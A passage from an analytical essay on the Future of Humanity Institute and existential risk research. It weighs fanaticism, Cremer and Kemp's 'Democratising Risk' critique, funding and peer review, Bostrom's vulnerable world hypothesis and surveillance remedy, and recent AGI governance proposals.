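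Ord and colleagues needed a similar judgment when some people complained that their formula would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, so the two risks cancel. Balfour's mugger has an answer to this, which is that two absurd risks are unlikely to be exactly equal and that, with stakes this large, even the smallest difference is enough to determine what to do.

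Fanaticism is the view that any guaranteed good is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. In *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that people who are unsure whether this view is right should mostly act as if it were. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that rejecting the view has severe problems of its own, such as ranking options in ways that are absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability or that depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

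The usual alternative is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested about one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. Either threshold would exclude the promise made by Bostrom's mugger, which has a probability of 10<sup>−16</sup>, but the results for work on existential risk are less clear. If spending a billion dollars has one chance in 100,000 of preventing a catastrophe, and there is a 1% chance that lasting safety would follow, the chance of securing that safety is one in ten million. A donor who gives $1,000 of that billion contributes about one chance in ten trillion. Both chances are below Borel's threshold and above Monton's. If the threshold lies between the two chances, at one in a trillion for example, the donor may ignore the effect of the single gift but not the combined effect of all the donors' gifts.

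## Narrow disciplines and shared assumptions

No formula can settle how plausible an unprecedented disaster is, so the judgment depends heavily on who makes it. The best-known criticism of the people making these judgments came from inside the field. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that the study of existential risk relied too heavily on the values, definitions and tools of one influential school. Cremer was then at FHI, and Luke Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose founding executive director had been FHI's administrator.

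### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call this school the techno-utopian approach. In the 2024 version of *Democratising Risk*, republished as a book chapter, they say it rests on transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives. Someone who holds all three views will think that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that people have an overwhelming duty to prevent this.

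Few authors hold every part of this package. Cremer and Kemp describe it as an ideal type, much as people speak of capitalism even though capitalist countries differ. As evidence of its influence, they report that Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013, which contain the standard definitions of existential risk, had 1,046 citations between them by May 2021, while a 2018 paper proposing a different framework had 24. They call the comparison imperfect. People also cite papers they disagree with, and much of the gap comes from the papers' ages. Bostrom's papers had each collected about 39 citations per year since publication and the newer one 8, which is a fivefold difference instead of a 44-fold one.

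Some readers doubted that the approach dominates the field. One, who had come to existential risk from patient safety and public health, had always thought of extinction as the extreme case of ordinary risk studies and was surprised to see the approach described as the standard view. Better evidence now comes from *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), which Kemp co-authored. It grouped 3,437 documents by the works they cite and found ten clusters. This result is hard to reconcile with a single school of thought, but the clusters correspond to the major risks, which fits another of Cremer and Kemp's complaints, that researchers divide the subject by hazard.

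### How a definition can contain a value

Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In his 2013 paper, he counts never reaching technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, as one such loss. Cremer and Kemp point out that if people lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress, this would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

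Anyone who follows the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" adds together the probabilities of all existential catastrophes, even though some may be worse than others. Suppose that banning a technology would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point and raise the chance of permanent stagnation by two. Someone who counts both as existential catastrophes would reject the ban, while someone who counts only extinction would support it, even if they agreed on every forecast. Cremer and Kemp are right that in such a case the choice of definition determines the conclusion before anyone has analysed the risk.

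Ord later defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, but this definition leaves open what that potential is. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" to work out what to aim for. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell which threats to remove before knowing what they threaten. They accept that nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction or a nuclear winter, so the difficulty mainly affects other cases, such as stagnation or an unusual form of society.

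They recommend studying the causes of extinction and catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. The separation would be useful even to people who share Bostrom's values. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of one in six as the chance of human extinction, but it covers every kind of existential catastrophe.

### One hazard or a chain of failures

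Researchers who study disasters usually divide a risk into four parts. The hazard is the event, such as a flood. Exposure is who and what lies in its path, and vulnerability is how easily they come to harm. Response is what people do about the hazard, which can increase the harm. These researchers also trace how one failure sets off others across borders and industries. According to Cremer and Kemp, most writers on existential risk look only at hazards and ask whether each one could kill everyone.

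Volcanoes show the difference. Ord concentrates on supervolcanoes because only the largest eruptions might threaten everyone. An analyst who starts from the hazard asks how often such eruptions happen, how much they would cool the planet, and whether anyone would find enough to eat. If the chance of such an eruption this century were one in 10,000, and it had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be one in a million. The analyst would leave out smaller eruptions.

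An analyst who starts from the system might instead consider a moderate eruption near a place where shipping lanes, data cables and factories are concentrated. In 2010, one in Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace for days. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century that an eruption cuts off such a hub, a 1% chance that the resulting shortages lead to a major war, and a one in 1,000 chance that the war ends in extinction. Multiplied together, these give a one in a million chance of extinction, the same as for the supervolcano. The advice would change, however, because spare cables and alternative shipping routes do nothing against a volcanic winter but might keep a moderate eruption from leading to war.

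The weakness of the second analysis is that all these numbers are invented. Like Carlsmith's, it is an argument with several uncertain steps, and the analyst can raise the total by thinking of more routes. Cremer and Kemp complain that researchers favour speculative hazards such as AI because nobody can yet rule out the stories about them, but a story that runs from an eruption to a war to extinction is speculative too. Still, they ask the better question, which is how much an event would add to the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world when it happens. A researcher who asks only what could kill everyone directly assumes that the indirect routes add nothing.

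FHI did not ignore these routes completely. Sandberg wrote a paper with two colleagues on prevention, response and resilience as layers of defence against extinction, and he joined the board of ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after the largest disasters. Ord also includes a category of "risk factors", which make existential catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody understands society well enough to sort direct risks from indirect ones. Kemp and Sandberg have since worked together on *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025), which connects the study of catastrophes with research on complex systems.

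### Whether FHI lacked the relevant expertise

Cremer and Kemp make several complaints about the researchers themselves, and each needs different evidence. To show that FHI lacked expertise, a critic has to find mistakes that a specialist would have prevented. Two candidates are the neglect of disaster research and what Cremer and Kemp call technological determinism, the assumption that people can do little to stop a technology from arriving. They say that scholars of science and technology in society have largely rejected this idea. Weather warfare is an apparent counterexample to it. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 treaty against such methods seems to have curtailed further research.

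Fifty years of restraint cannot refute the conjecture that every useful technology will eventually appear, because the conjecture has no deadline. But it does count against the practical conclusion that trying to stop a technology is hopeless, and a historian of arms control would probably have said so early.

The usual reply is that FHI drew on many disciplines besides philosophy. Sandberg reports that it brought together people from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. It later had a biosafety team, which warned colleagues early in 2020 to prepare to work from home. Its researchers also set up a forecasting project that advised several governments during the pandemic. Its largest team worked on AI governance under Allan Dafoe, a political scientist. From 2018 FHI funded doctoral students in subjects including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology.

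This is a good answer to the charge that FHI had only one discipline, but a weaker one for macrostrategy, where the missing expertise depends on the argument. A virologist at the institute can improve an estimate of pandemic risk but has no special knowledge of whether states can restrain a technology. Cremer and Kemp also make a narrower claim, that analytic moral philosophers dominate the highest levels of the field, and a list of doctoral students does not address it.

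### What the dispute with the faculty explains

Sandberg partly agrees with the critics. He writes that a team with varied backgrounds and disciplines was valuable but hard to assemble, and that it was nearly impossible to hire senior people from disciplines outside the philosophy faculty. The university's preference for conventional academic careers also kept FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups.

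The trouble grew as the institute expanded. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. Much of it went unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and, from 2020, froze the institute's recruitment and fundraising. The AI governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions. One administrator invented a unit of work called the "Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

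This history is a fair defence against the charge that FHI's leaders did not want other disciplines, but it supports the charge that the institute's conclusions were less reliable because senior people from those disciplines were missing. A gap in an argument's political science weakens the argument even if a faculty's rules caused the gap. The rules also explain only part of it, since FHI could bring in outsiders through joint papers, visitors and paid reviews, and often used some of these. Sandberg says that his account is not unbiased. He admits that FHI invested too little in university politics and several times seriously misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages.

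### When colleagues make the same mistake

The members of a group can have plenty of expertise and still make the same mistakes. From 2013 to 2016, FHI studied this problem in insurance, working with Amlin on whether insurers that rely on the same few catastrophe models might all fail at once.

The same reasoning applies to researchers. Suppose 40 people, FHI's number at its peak, each estimate some quantity, and each estimate has an expected squared error of 1. If their errors are unrelated and equally likely to fall on either side, the average of the estimates has an expected squared error of only 1/40. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of *ρ*, it is

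*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ 40.

With *ρ* at one half, this comes to 0.51, so the 40 researchers together are about as accurate as two independent ones. A more varied group, with *ρ* at 0.1, would have an error of 0.25 even if each member's squared error were twice as large. If it were five times as large, the varied group's error would be 0.61, and the uniform group would be more accurate.

Cremer and Kemp go further and say gains from diversity outweigh gains from making individuals more accurate. They rely on Lu Hong and Scott Page's model, in which a varied group of problem-solvers beats a group of the best individuals. The model assumes that the problem-solvers all agree which of two solutions is better. Macrostrategists often cannot tell which of two answers is better, and when the dispute is about values, they do not agree on what "better" means. So the model gives some support to hiring people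 who think differently, but it does not show that diversity generally matters more than individual accuracy.

Nobody has measured how strongly errors were correlated at FHI. That would require many forecasts by its members on questions that now have answers, and a comparison with outsiders' forecasts. The indirect evidence is mixed. Sandberg estimates that FHI extended the contracts of about 30% of the people it hired, and says this selected for those who truly loved the work. Such people may well share assumptions, though he says FHI also prized interesting perspectives and tolerated eccentrics. In *Epistemics (Part 1: Introduction)*, Thorstad (2023) warns that the effective altruism movement trusts a few famous figures too readily, which can make opinions converge too early. But Garfinkel questioned the standard arguments about AI while at FHI, and Cremer wrote *Democratising Risk* there.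 Outsiders are not always more accurate, since superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated progress in AI even more than the specialists did.

### Whether unusual values change the conclusions

The evidence that the techno-utopian approach is unrepresentative is suggestive but indirect. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Neither survey measured the beliefs of existential risk researchers. A proper test would put the same questions to those researchers and to the public in many countries.

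Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular value may still be correct. A criticism of method depends on whether different values would lead to different conclusions. One commenter imagined someone with no interest in transhumanism, who wants eight billion ordinary people to go on living happily on Earth for 100,000 years and values future generations at 1% of the present one. The commenter thought this person would, for many practical purposes, make the same decisions as a techno-utopian.

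The arithmetic supports part of this. If people live for 80 years, 100,000 years would contain about ten trillion lives. If each counts for 1% of a present life, together they count for as much as 100 billion present lives, about twelve times the number of people now alive. This person has a strong reason to spend money on preventing extinction, assuming that humanity would otherwise last that long, which Thorstad would dispute. But on Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives on Earth, all counted equally, future lives outweigh the present population by more than a million to one. Only stakes on that scale could make existential risk outweigh nearly every other cause, and the moderate view does not imply that stagnation would be a catastrophe. The case for preventing extinction therefore depends much less on particular values than does the claim that it comes before everything else.

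Another commenter saw nothing wrong with a field whose members have unusual values. People naturally work on what they care about most, the commenter argued, and those with other values dominate most other fields. A third participant replied that this division of labour fails when the researchers recommend something that would affect everyone, such as worldwide surveillance. The commenter answered that many other groups would have a say before any government adopted it.

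Cremer and Kemp want to widen the field's membership and have assemblies of ordinary citizens consider its policy recommendations. Some readers could not tell what this would mean for research, and one objected that their paper never mentions how hard it is to give future generations a voice in a democracy. The right remedy also depends on the complaint, since citizens can say which risks they are willing to accept, but the field needs people who study shipping and disasters to work out how an eruption would affect shipping.

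### What peer review would catch

Academic journals send papers, usually anonymously, to independent experts who can recommend rejection or demand changes. Thorstad contrasts this with the blog posts, podcasts and foundation reports in which effective altruists publish much of their work. Often nobody vets these. When a foundation does commission reviews, the reviewers often share the movement's outlook, and they cannot reject the work. In a later comment, Thorstad recalls that some of the academic reviews Open Philanthropy commissioned were unenthusiastic and that the foundation did not always act on them.

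The complaint applies more to the wider movement than to FHI. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, and several of the disputed works, including "Astronomical Waste" and "Probing the Improbable", appeared in academic journals. But referees can check only what they know. An ethics journal will probably send a paper on the far future to ethicists, who may examine its moral premises closely but accept its assumptions about technology or population without comment.

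Some evidence suggests that referees recognise good work. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna found that papers submitted to four leading economics journals later received more citations if referees had recommended them more strongly. Citations show that other researchers found a paper useful, but this is weaker evidence that the paper is right, particularly if those researchers share its assumptions.

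Thorstad's experience shows that referees have shared assumptions too. One editor rejected his paper on the theorems about power-seeking machines because the arguments it criticised were so poor that publishing a rebuttal might make them look respectable. A referee for another of his papers thought he had been too generous to existential risk research, so he strengthened his criticism. If journals turn away both speculative work and criticism of it, the debate moves to blogs, where it gets less scrutiny from people outside the movement. Sandberg adds that in FHI's early years, the need to publish papers that other academics would recognise pushed its researchers towards less relevant topics.

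### Money and the reception of criticism

Thorstad describes three ways in which rich donors can distort research. Institutes and prizes give a subject prestige it has not earned, researchers move to better-funded topics, and published opinions shift towards those the donors hold. The last effect can occur without dishonesty, because donors may simply look for work that makes sense to them.

FHI was exposed to this risk. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was more than three times the roughly £4.2 million that Sandberg lists from the institute's main funders up to 2016. Sandberg writes that support from a foundation aligned with FHI's mission freed the institute's researchers to do what they thought mattered most. Even if he is right, Thorstad's worry would still apply, because a funder that already agrees with an institute has no reason to interfere. To show an actual bias, someone would have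 to compare the conclusions of researchers who had this money with those of similar researchers who did not, and nobody seems to have done so. At least one case counts against such a bias, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, helped pay for Thorstad's criticism of the power-seeking theorems.

In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post announcing the paper *Democratising Risk*, Cremer (2021) says that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree, and the published text was version 28. Some reviewers engaged with the arguments and improved them. Others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Cremer did not know whether that fear was justified.

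Several funders replied that it was not. MacAskill said he was sorry and offered to help fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. A commenter speaking for Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had given the warning did not speak for the foundation. The head of EA Funds, another grant-maker in the movement, said the organization wanted to pay for such critiques.

These replies are good evidence of what the funders intended, but they do not show that the fear was harmless. Senior researchers who believe that criticism will cost them grants may keep quiet even if they are wrong, and Cremer reports that people who privately agreed with the paper asked her not to name them. The evidence is one side's account of private conversations, so it cannot show how common the pressure was, but it does show that an outsider could not safely take a lack of published dissent as agreement.

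Some of the hostility may also have been a reaction to the paper's quality. A widely supported comment complained that the paper covered too much and often asserted a problem without answering the obvious replies. For example, the paper says it is unclear why speeding up safer technologies and slowing down dangerous ones should be easier than banning the dangerous ones, but it does not present supporters' case for the first approach. Cremer answered that she and Kemp had meant to list open questions, as a research agenda does, and that no other paper in the field has to answer every possible objection.

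Cremer's post calls for breaking up the large funding bodies and making researchers less dependent on them. Commenters pointed out that only the foundations could break themselves up, and that even with many funders, each would still have to tell bad work from work it merely dislikes. That is true, but the number of funders affects how much harm a mistake does. If a funder wrongly rejects a good critic 30% of the time, a good critic with one possible funder has a 30% chance of getting nothing. With three funders who judge independently, the chance is under 3%, though it rises back towards 30% if they all take advice from the same people.

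## Recommendations and the institutions that would carry them out

Even if independent critics improve an argument and everyone accepts its conclusion, the conclusion may still be poor advice, because it may describe a better state of the world without identifying who could bring it about. A minister advised to "minimize existential risk" would still need to know which body would act, why it would want to, what law would let it, and what would happen if it did the job badly.

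Sometimes it does no harm for a recommendation to leave out who should carry it out and how, because other people work out the details later. The omission matters more if a government adopts the goal and chooses its own means. A security service ordered to prevent engineered pandemics might help laboratories improve their procedures, or it might start reading everyone's messages and continue after the danger has passed. Cremer and Kemp illustrate the problem with a paper in which Bostrom considers global surveillance.

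### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial inventions), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, not careful policy.

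Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where it took only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In that world, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet only by telling them the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists affected would have tried to guess why. The government probably wouldn't have found the political will to confiscate glass and batteries until several cities had been destroyed.

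According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of the population.

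Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot watch people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. The motives of people and governments vary widely, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

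Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, each with an imagined example.

| Type | How devastation happens | Example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing, in every country |
| 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by using a destructive ability | Missile submarines become easy to find, so whoever attacks first survives | Global governance |
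| 2b, "worse global warming" | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | The climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Global governance and ordinary regulation |
| 0, "surprising strangelets" | Well-meaning people use a technology with a hidden danger | A physics experiment converts the Earth into strange matter | More caution, if everyone is cautious |

These stories show only that black balls are conceivable. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn contains one, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

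### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom dismisses a halt to all invention as unrealistic and ruinous, but he supports holding back especially dangerous technologies, such as enriching uranium with lasers, and speeding up protective ones. He expects little from attempts to change people's motives. The remaining general defences are policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt at mass destruction and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate.

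To show what such policing could involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI programs scan the recordings and send anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Watching everybody would cost $140 per person per year, or about a trillion dollars in total, which Bostrom puts at less than 1% of world output. He gave the tag an Orwellian name as a reminder of the other ways a government might use it.

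He writes much less about global governance. Once it is effective, he writes, "the solution becomes trivial", because the authority can forbid states to use the technology destructively. But he defines a world with effective global governance as one with a reliable way to solve such problems, so the claim adds very little. He doesn't explain how states that have kept nuclear weapons for decades would accept an authority that could take them away. He adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a single superpower able to impose safety on everyone else would theoretically be enough.

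Bostrom uses nuclear history to argue for preparing early. Both superpowers knew that nuclear war could begin at any time, yet they achieved only limited disarmament, so nobody should count on quick cooperation after a black ball appears. A surveillance system would also take years to build, and there might be only hours or days of warning. He raises the possibility of building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused.

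The same history makes his remedy look less achievable. If a danger that everyone acknowledged did not produce the necessary institutions, a hypothetical one probably won't. The Montreal Protocol, which he mentions in a note, is a more encouraging precedent. Governments used it to protect the ozone layer by agreeing to restrict particular chemicals, without setting up a general authority over states.

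Bostrom says he has given "a pro tanto reason to support strengthening surveillance capabilities and preventive policing systems", and a similar reason to favour a global regime capable of decisive action. A pro tanto reason counts in favour of something but can be outweighed, and he continues, "we have not settled whether these things would be desirable all-things-considered". The strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he gives no probability.

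Bostrom's summary for policymakers is less guarded. He writes that civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions. In some scenarios, the system would be needed before anyone makes the invention. The claim is still conditional, but a hurried official could read it as a proposal. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* summarises Bostrom as arguing for enlarged state capacity, and Cremer and Kemp call surveillance and extreme policing his "preferred solution". Both leave out the condition, much as Nordmann complained that people do with if-and-then sentences.

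### How the remedy could do harm

Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that a measure taken against a risk will itself do serious harm. They argue that a threat of extinction is a perfect excuse for emergency powers, which rulers often keep after the emergency ends.

Cremer and Kemp's most relevant precedent is the American response to nuclear weapons. Because an attack might come suddenly, the United States gave the president alone the power to launch a nuclear strike. It also made its military and intelligence services more secretive than they had ever been. Cremer and Kemp doubt that the secrecy did much to stop the weapons from spreading, but say it weakened democratic control.

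Nobody can test whether a more open arrangement would have been as safe during the Cold War, but the people who first warned of the danger clearly did not get the institutions they wanted. As Bostrom recounts, Szilard and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, and after the war many of the scientists who had built the bomb favoured international control of atomic energy, but by then they had little say.

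Surveillance on Bostrom's scale would also make many mistakes. He thinks more than one person in a million may belong to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If a system caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would miss 80 plotters and flag about eight million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably accept the imprisonment of 100 innocent people per plotter. Staying within that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000.

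A fairly good policing system might reduce risk by much less than the share of attacks it stops. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of potential attackers would lower the risk from easy weapons by only 5% to 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed lies between one and 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, and that 100,000 people are willing to attack. There are five tenfold ranges, and halving the attackers removes 0.3 of one, which lowers the risk by 6%. By the same reasoning, police who stop 90% of attacks lower the risk by 20%, and police who stop 99% lower it by 40%, though people would still bear the full intrusion of the system.

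Abuse is a separate problem from error, and Bostrom describes it in detail. He writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or help an intolerant majority suppress unusual ways of life. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He calls a system that is ready but unused "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce the danger, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and showing officials only the information they need. A careful project begun in calm times might also forestall a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. He leaves for further study how likely such safeguards are to work in practice.

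That omission matters because he deliberately set the threshold for devastation below existential catastrophe, while a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by his own earlier definition. Suppose there is a 10% chance of devastation and humanity would fail to recover in one such case out of ten, which makes the existential risk 1%. If surveillance prevents the devastation entirely but carries a 2% chance of permanent tyranny, it saves many lives but doubles the existential risk. Someone who follows "Minimize existential risk!" would have to reject the surveillance, while someone who cares mainly about people now alive might accept it.

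Cremer and Kemp add that the militaries, technology companies and powerful states that create the worst dangers often control the surveillance too. Bostrom accepts a similar point about dangers from states. He says better domestic control might make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

They are less fair to him about the alternative of stopping dangerous technologies. They report that he considers it "hardly realistic" to discontinue certain developments, but he applies that phrase to ending technological development altogether, and he goes on to recommend limited restraint.

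### The Long Reflection

Ord's "Long Reflection" has a similar gap. He would postpone this discussion of humanity's aims until existential risk is very low, and writes that if we reach safety, "we will have time to think".

Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. Someone who hopes to overcome the limits of human biology sees slower technological progress as a danger, while other people see faster progress as one. People disagreed bitterly about which sacrifices to make even during COVID-19, a much smaller crisis. The decisions made to reach safety would therefore favour some views of the future before the discussion had begun.

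Somebody would also have to enforce the Long Reflection. If one country began settling other planets or redesigning its children while everyone else was still talking, it might decide the matter for them. Preventing this worldwide until the discussion ended would take much the same global authority as Bostrom's remedy for black balls. Ord could answer that he is describing an aim, and that people who agree on little else can agree to avoid extinction, which Cremer and Kemp accept. But as an aim, the Long Reflection is a reason to keep options open, and no existing body could adopt it as a plan.

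Cremer and Kemp's own remedy, citizens' assemblies, is open to the same objection. They point out that assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping reforms, but a government can ignore a recommendation. They also don't explain who would convene an assembly for the whole world or give its decisions any force.

### Whether later work filled the gaps

Defenders of FHI see a division of labour in which abstract work comes first and institutional design later. Sandberg describes the institute's job as finding neglected topics, showing that they matter, inventing concepts for studying them, and handing the topics to others as they mature. Bostrom similarly presents his 2019 paper as an attempt to put up some signposts.

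FHI also did some of the later work itself. Its staff advised the British government and the United Nations, and it had teams for biosecurity and AI governance. The Oxford Martin School, FHI's first home within the university, pressed FHI's researchers to show what practical effects their findings could have and supported their policy work abroad. "Future Proof", a 2021 report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that Ord co-wrote, recommended that the British government create the post of chief risk officer.

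Cremer and Kemp cite much of this influence as a reason for concern. The UN secretary-general had mentioned existential risks in a report on the organisation's future, and Boris Johnson had referred to Ord while prime minister. To them this shows that a small, unrepresentative group had gained influence with powerful people. It also shows that FHI's researchers took institutions seriously, but the defence works only if their abstract work helped with the practical work.

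In at least one case, FHI researchers applied a general concept to a specific field. In 2011 Bostrom published a general account of information hazards, the risks that arise from spreading true information. In 2019 several of FHI's biosecurity researchers and a colleague applied the concept in "Information Hazards in Biotechnology". The concept is useful in biotechnology because the usual controls restrict access to dangerous microbes, while knowledge and equipment are becoming the larger worry.

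Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" suggests some modest first steps for limiting access to dangerous biotechnology, such as background checks on laboratory staff and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. But American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already had to assess their staff, and access controls had become more important after the anthrax attacks of 2001. A minister could support such measures without knowing the hypothesis. It mainly adds a warning that they may not be enough, and the further remedies it points to lack an institutional plan.

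Those who take over a topic can also inherit its assumptions. According to Cremer and Kemp, Ord recommended research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying, stopping or democratically controlling its development, and "Future Proof" echoed him. They suspect that this preference rests on an unstated belief that nobody can stop the technology. If they are right, a questionable premise passed into advice for a government, though it was supposed to be caught at that later stage.

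### Whether organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announce STABL, a nonprofit research organisation to study what holds back the effects of AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of "human and organizational change" will limit the pace of transformation more than technical progress will.

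Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as one example, since AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. The people their essay calls technological determinists overlook the trials and expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Others think the trials settle the question. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could test drugs faster, for instance by replacing some trials with computer simulation, and what prevents them from doing so. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, had already contrasted their outlook with visions of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

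If they are right, a recommendation that doesn't mention organisations omits much of what determines when anything will happen. But their view fits the benefits of AI better than deliberate harm. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before it can use a new technology. A lone attacker can use one of Bostrom's easy weapons without doing either, so slow organisations would mostly delay the defence.

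This may be why the essay puts resilience, which it calls the most neglected defence, at the centre of its approach. Preparations such as spare hospital capacity help no matter who caused the disaster, and they do not require surveillance of the whole population. They would do little against a weapon that kills everyone at once, but could make a large difference against many smaller attacks. The essay sets out a research agenda, so it does not yet specify which institutions should change or how.

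### Bostrom's proposal of 2025

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI while people and governments around the world buy their shares. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing dangerous products, but would promise not to seize the companies.

Bostrom describes institutions in far more detail here than in his urn argument. He identifies the actors, lists their powers and considers what each would gain. Foreign governments that own shares would have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it, and wealthy investors would have a personal interest in opposing its seizure. He prefers established company and property law to a new international organisation because it has already been tested. To make promises more credible, he suggests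 placing data centres abroad, or giving several countries electronic keys so that, for example, any two-thirds of those countries could together shut the centres down.

He also compares the proposal with realistic alternatives. An American state project would exclude nearly 96% of humanity from ownership. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for an American project in which every citizen has an equal stake.

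The comparison is more convincing for profits than for control. In Bostrom's illustration, each ordinary share carries one vote, and each share in a class that founders might hold carries 1,000. If the founders' shares make up 1% of the total and the rest are ordinary, the founders have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the figures are only an example and that voting rights should ideally be widespread too, but existing owners would have to agree to give up control.

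The proposal is partly based on FHI's abstract work. Bostrom cites the AI governance team's research agenda and a mathematical model, written with two FHI colleagues, of developers who neglect safety to win a race. He does not cite the vulnerable world hypothesis, and he leaves international agreements to be added "to whatever extent is desirable and feasible". This suggests that the institutional design used FHI's analysis of particular problems but not its most sweeping remedy.

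Part of the earlier gap remains. Bostrom calls the rules that governments impose on AI "the other half" of the picture but leaves their details outside the paper's scope. Those rules would determine when a regulator could halt a dangerous system. He also worries that AI may advance too fast for ordinary regulation, in which case much would depend on the judgment and values of whoever held key positions at the time. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, expect organisations to slow the effects of AI.

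In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo" and says he is not highly confident in it, but wants people to be able to compare it with other options. Forethought is developing one of those options, and its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours a project run jointly by several countries. It lists better security and less racing among the possible advantages over regulated private companies, and concentration of power among the dangers. Both proposals are detailed enough for a lawyer or diplomat to find specific faults in them.

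According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, Wei Dai objects that Bostrom's open global investment model would reward company leaders and early investors for increasing existential risk. Bostrom replies that it might be bad to impose financial penalties on people retroactively for following existing incentives, and that moral praise and blame are more suitable. He accepts that governments could raise taxes, though not to nearly 100%.

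Other critics doubt that any government, even the American one, can credibly promise never to seize such a valuable company. Bostrom answers that this affects how likely the model is to be implemented, not how desirable it is, and that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the country's commitments. But a state that repays its debts may still seize a company it considers vital to its security. Bostrom also recommends the model largely because it is realistic, so he cannot separate its merits from the chance that the government would break its promise.

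## The defence from decisions under deep uncertainty

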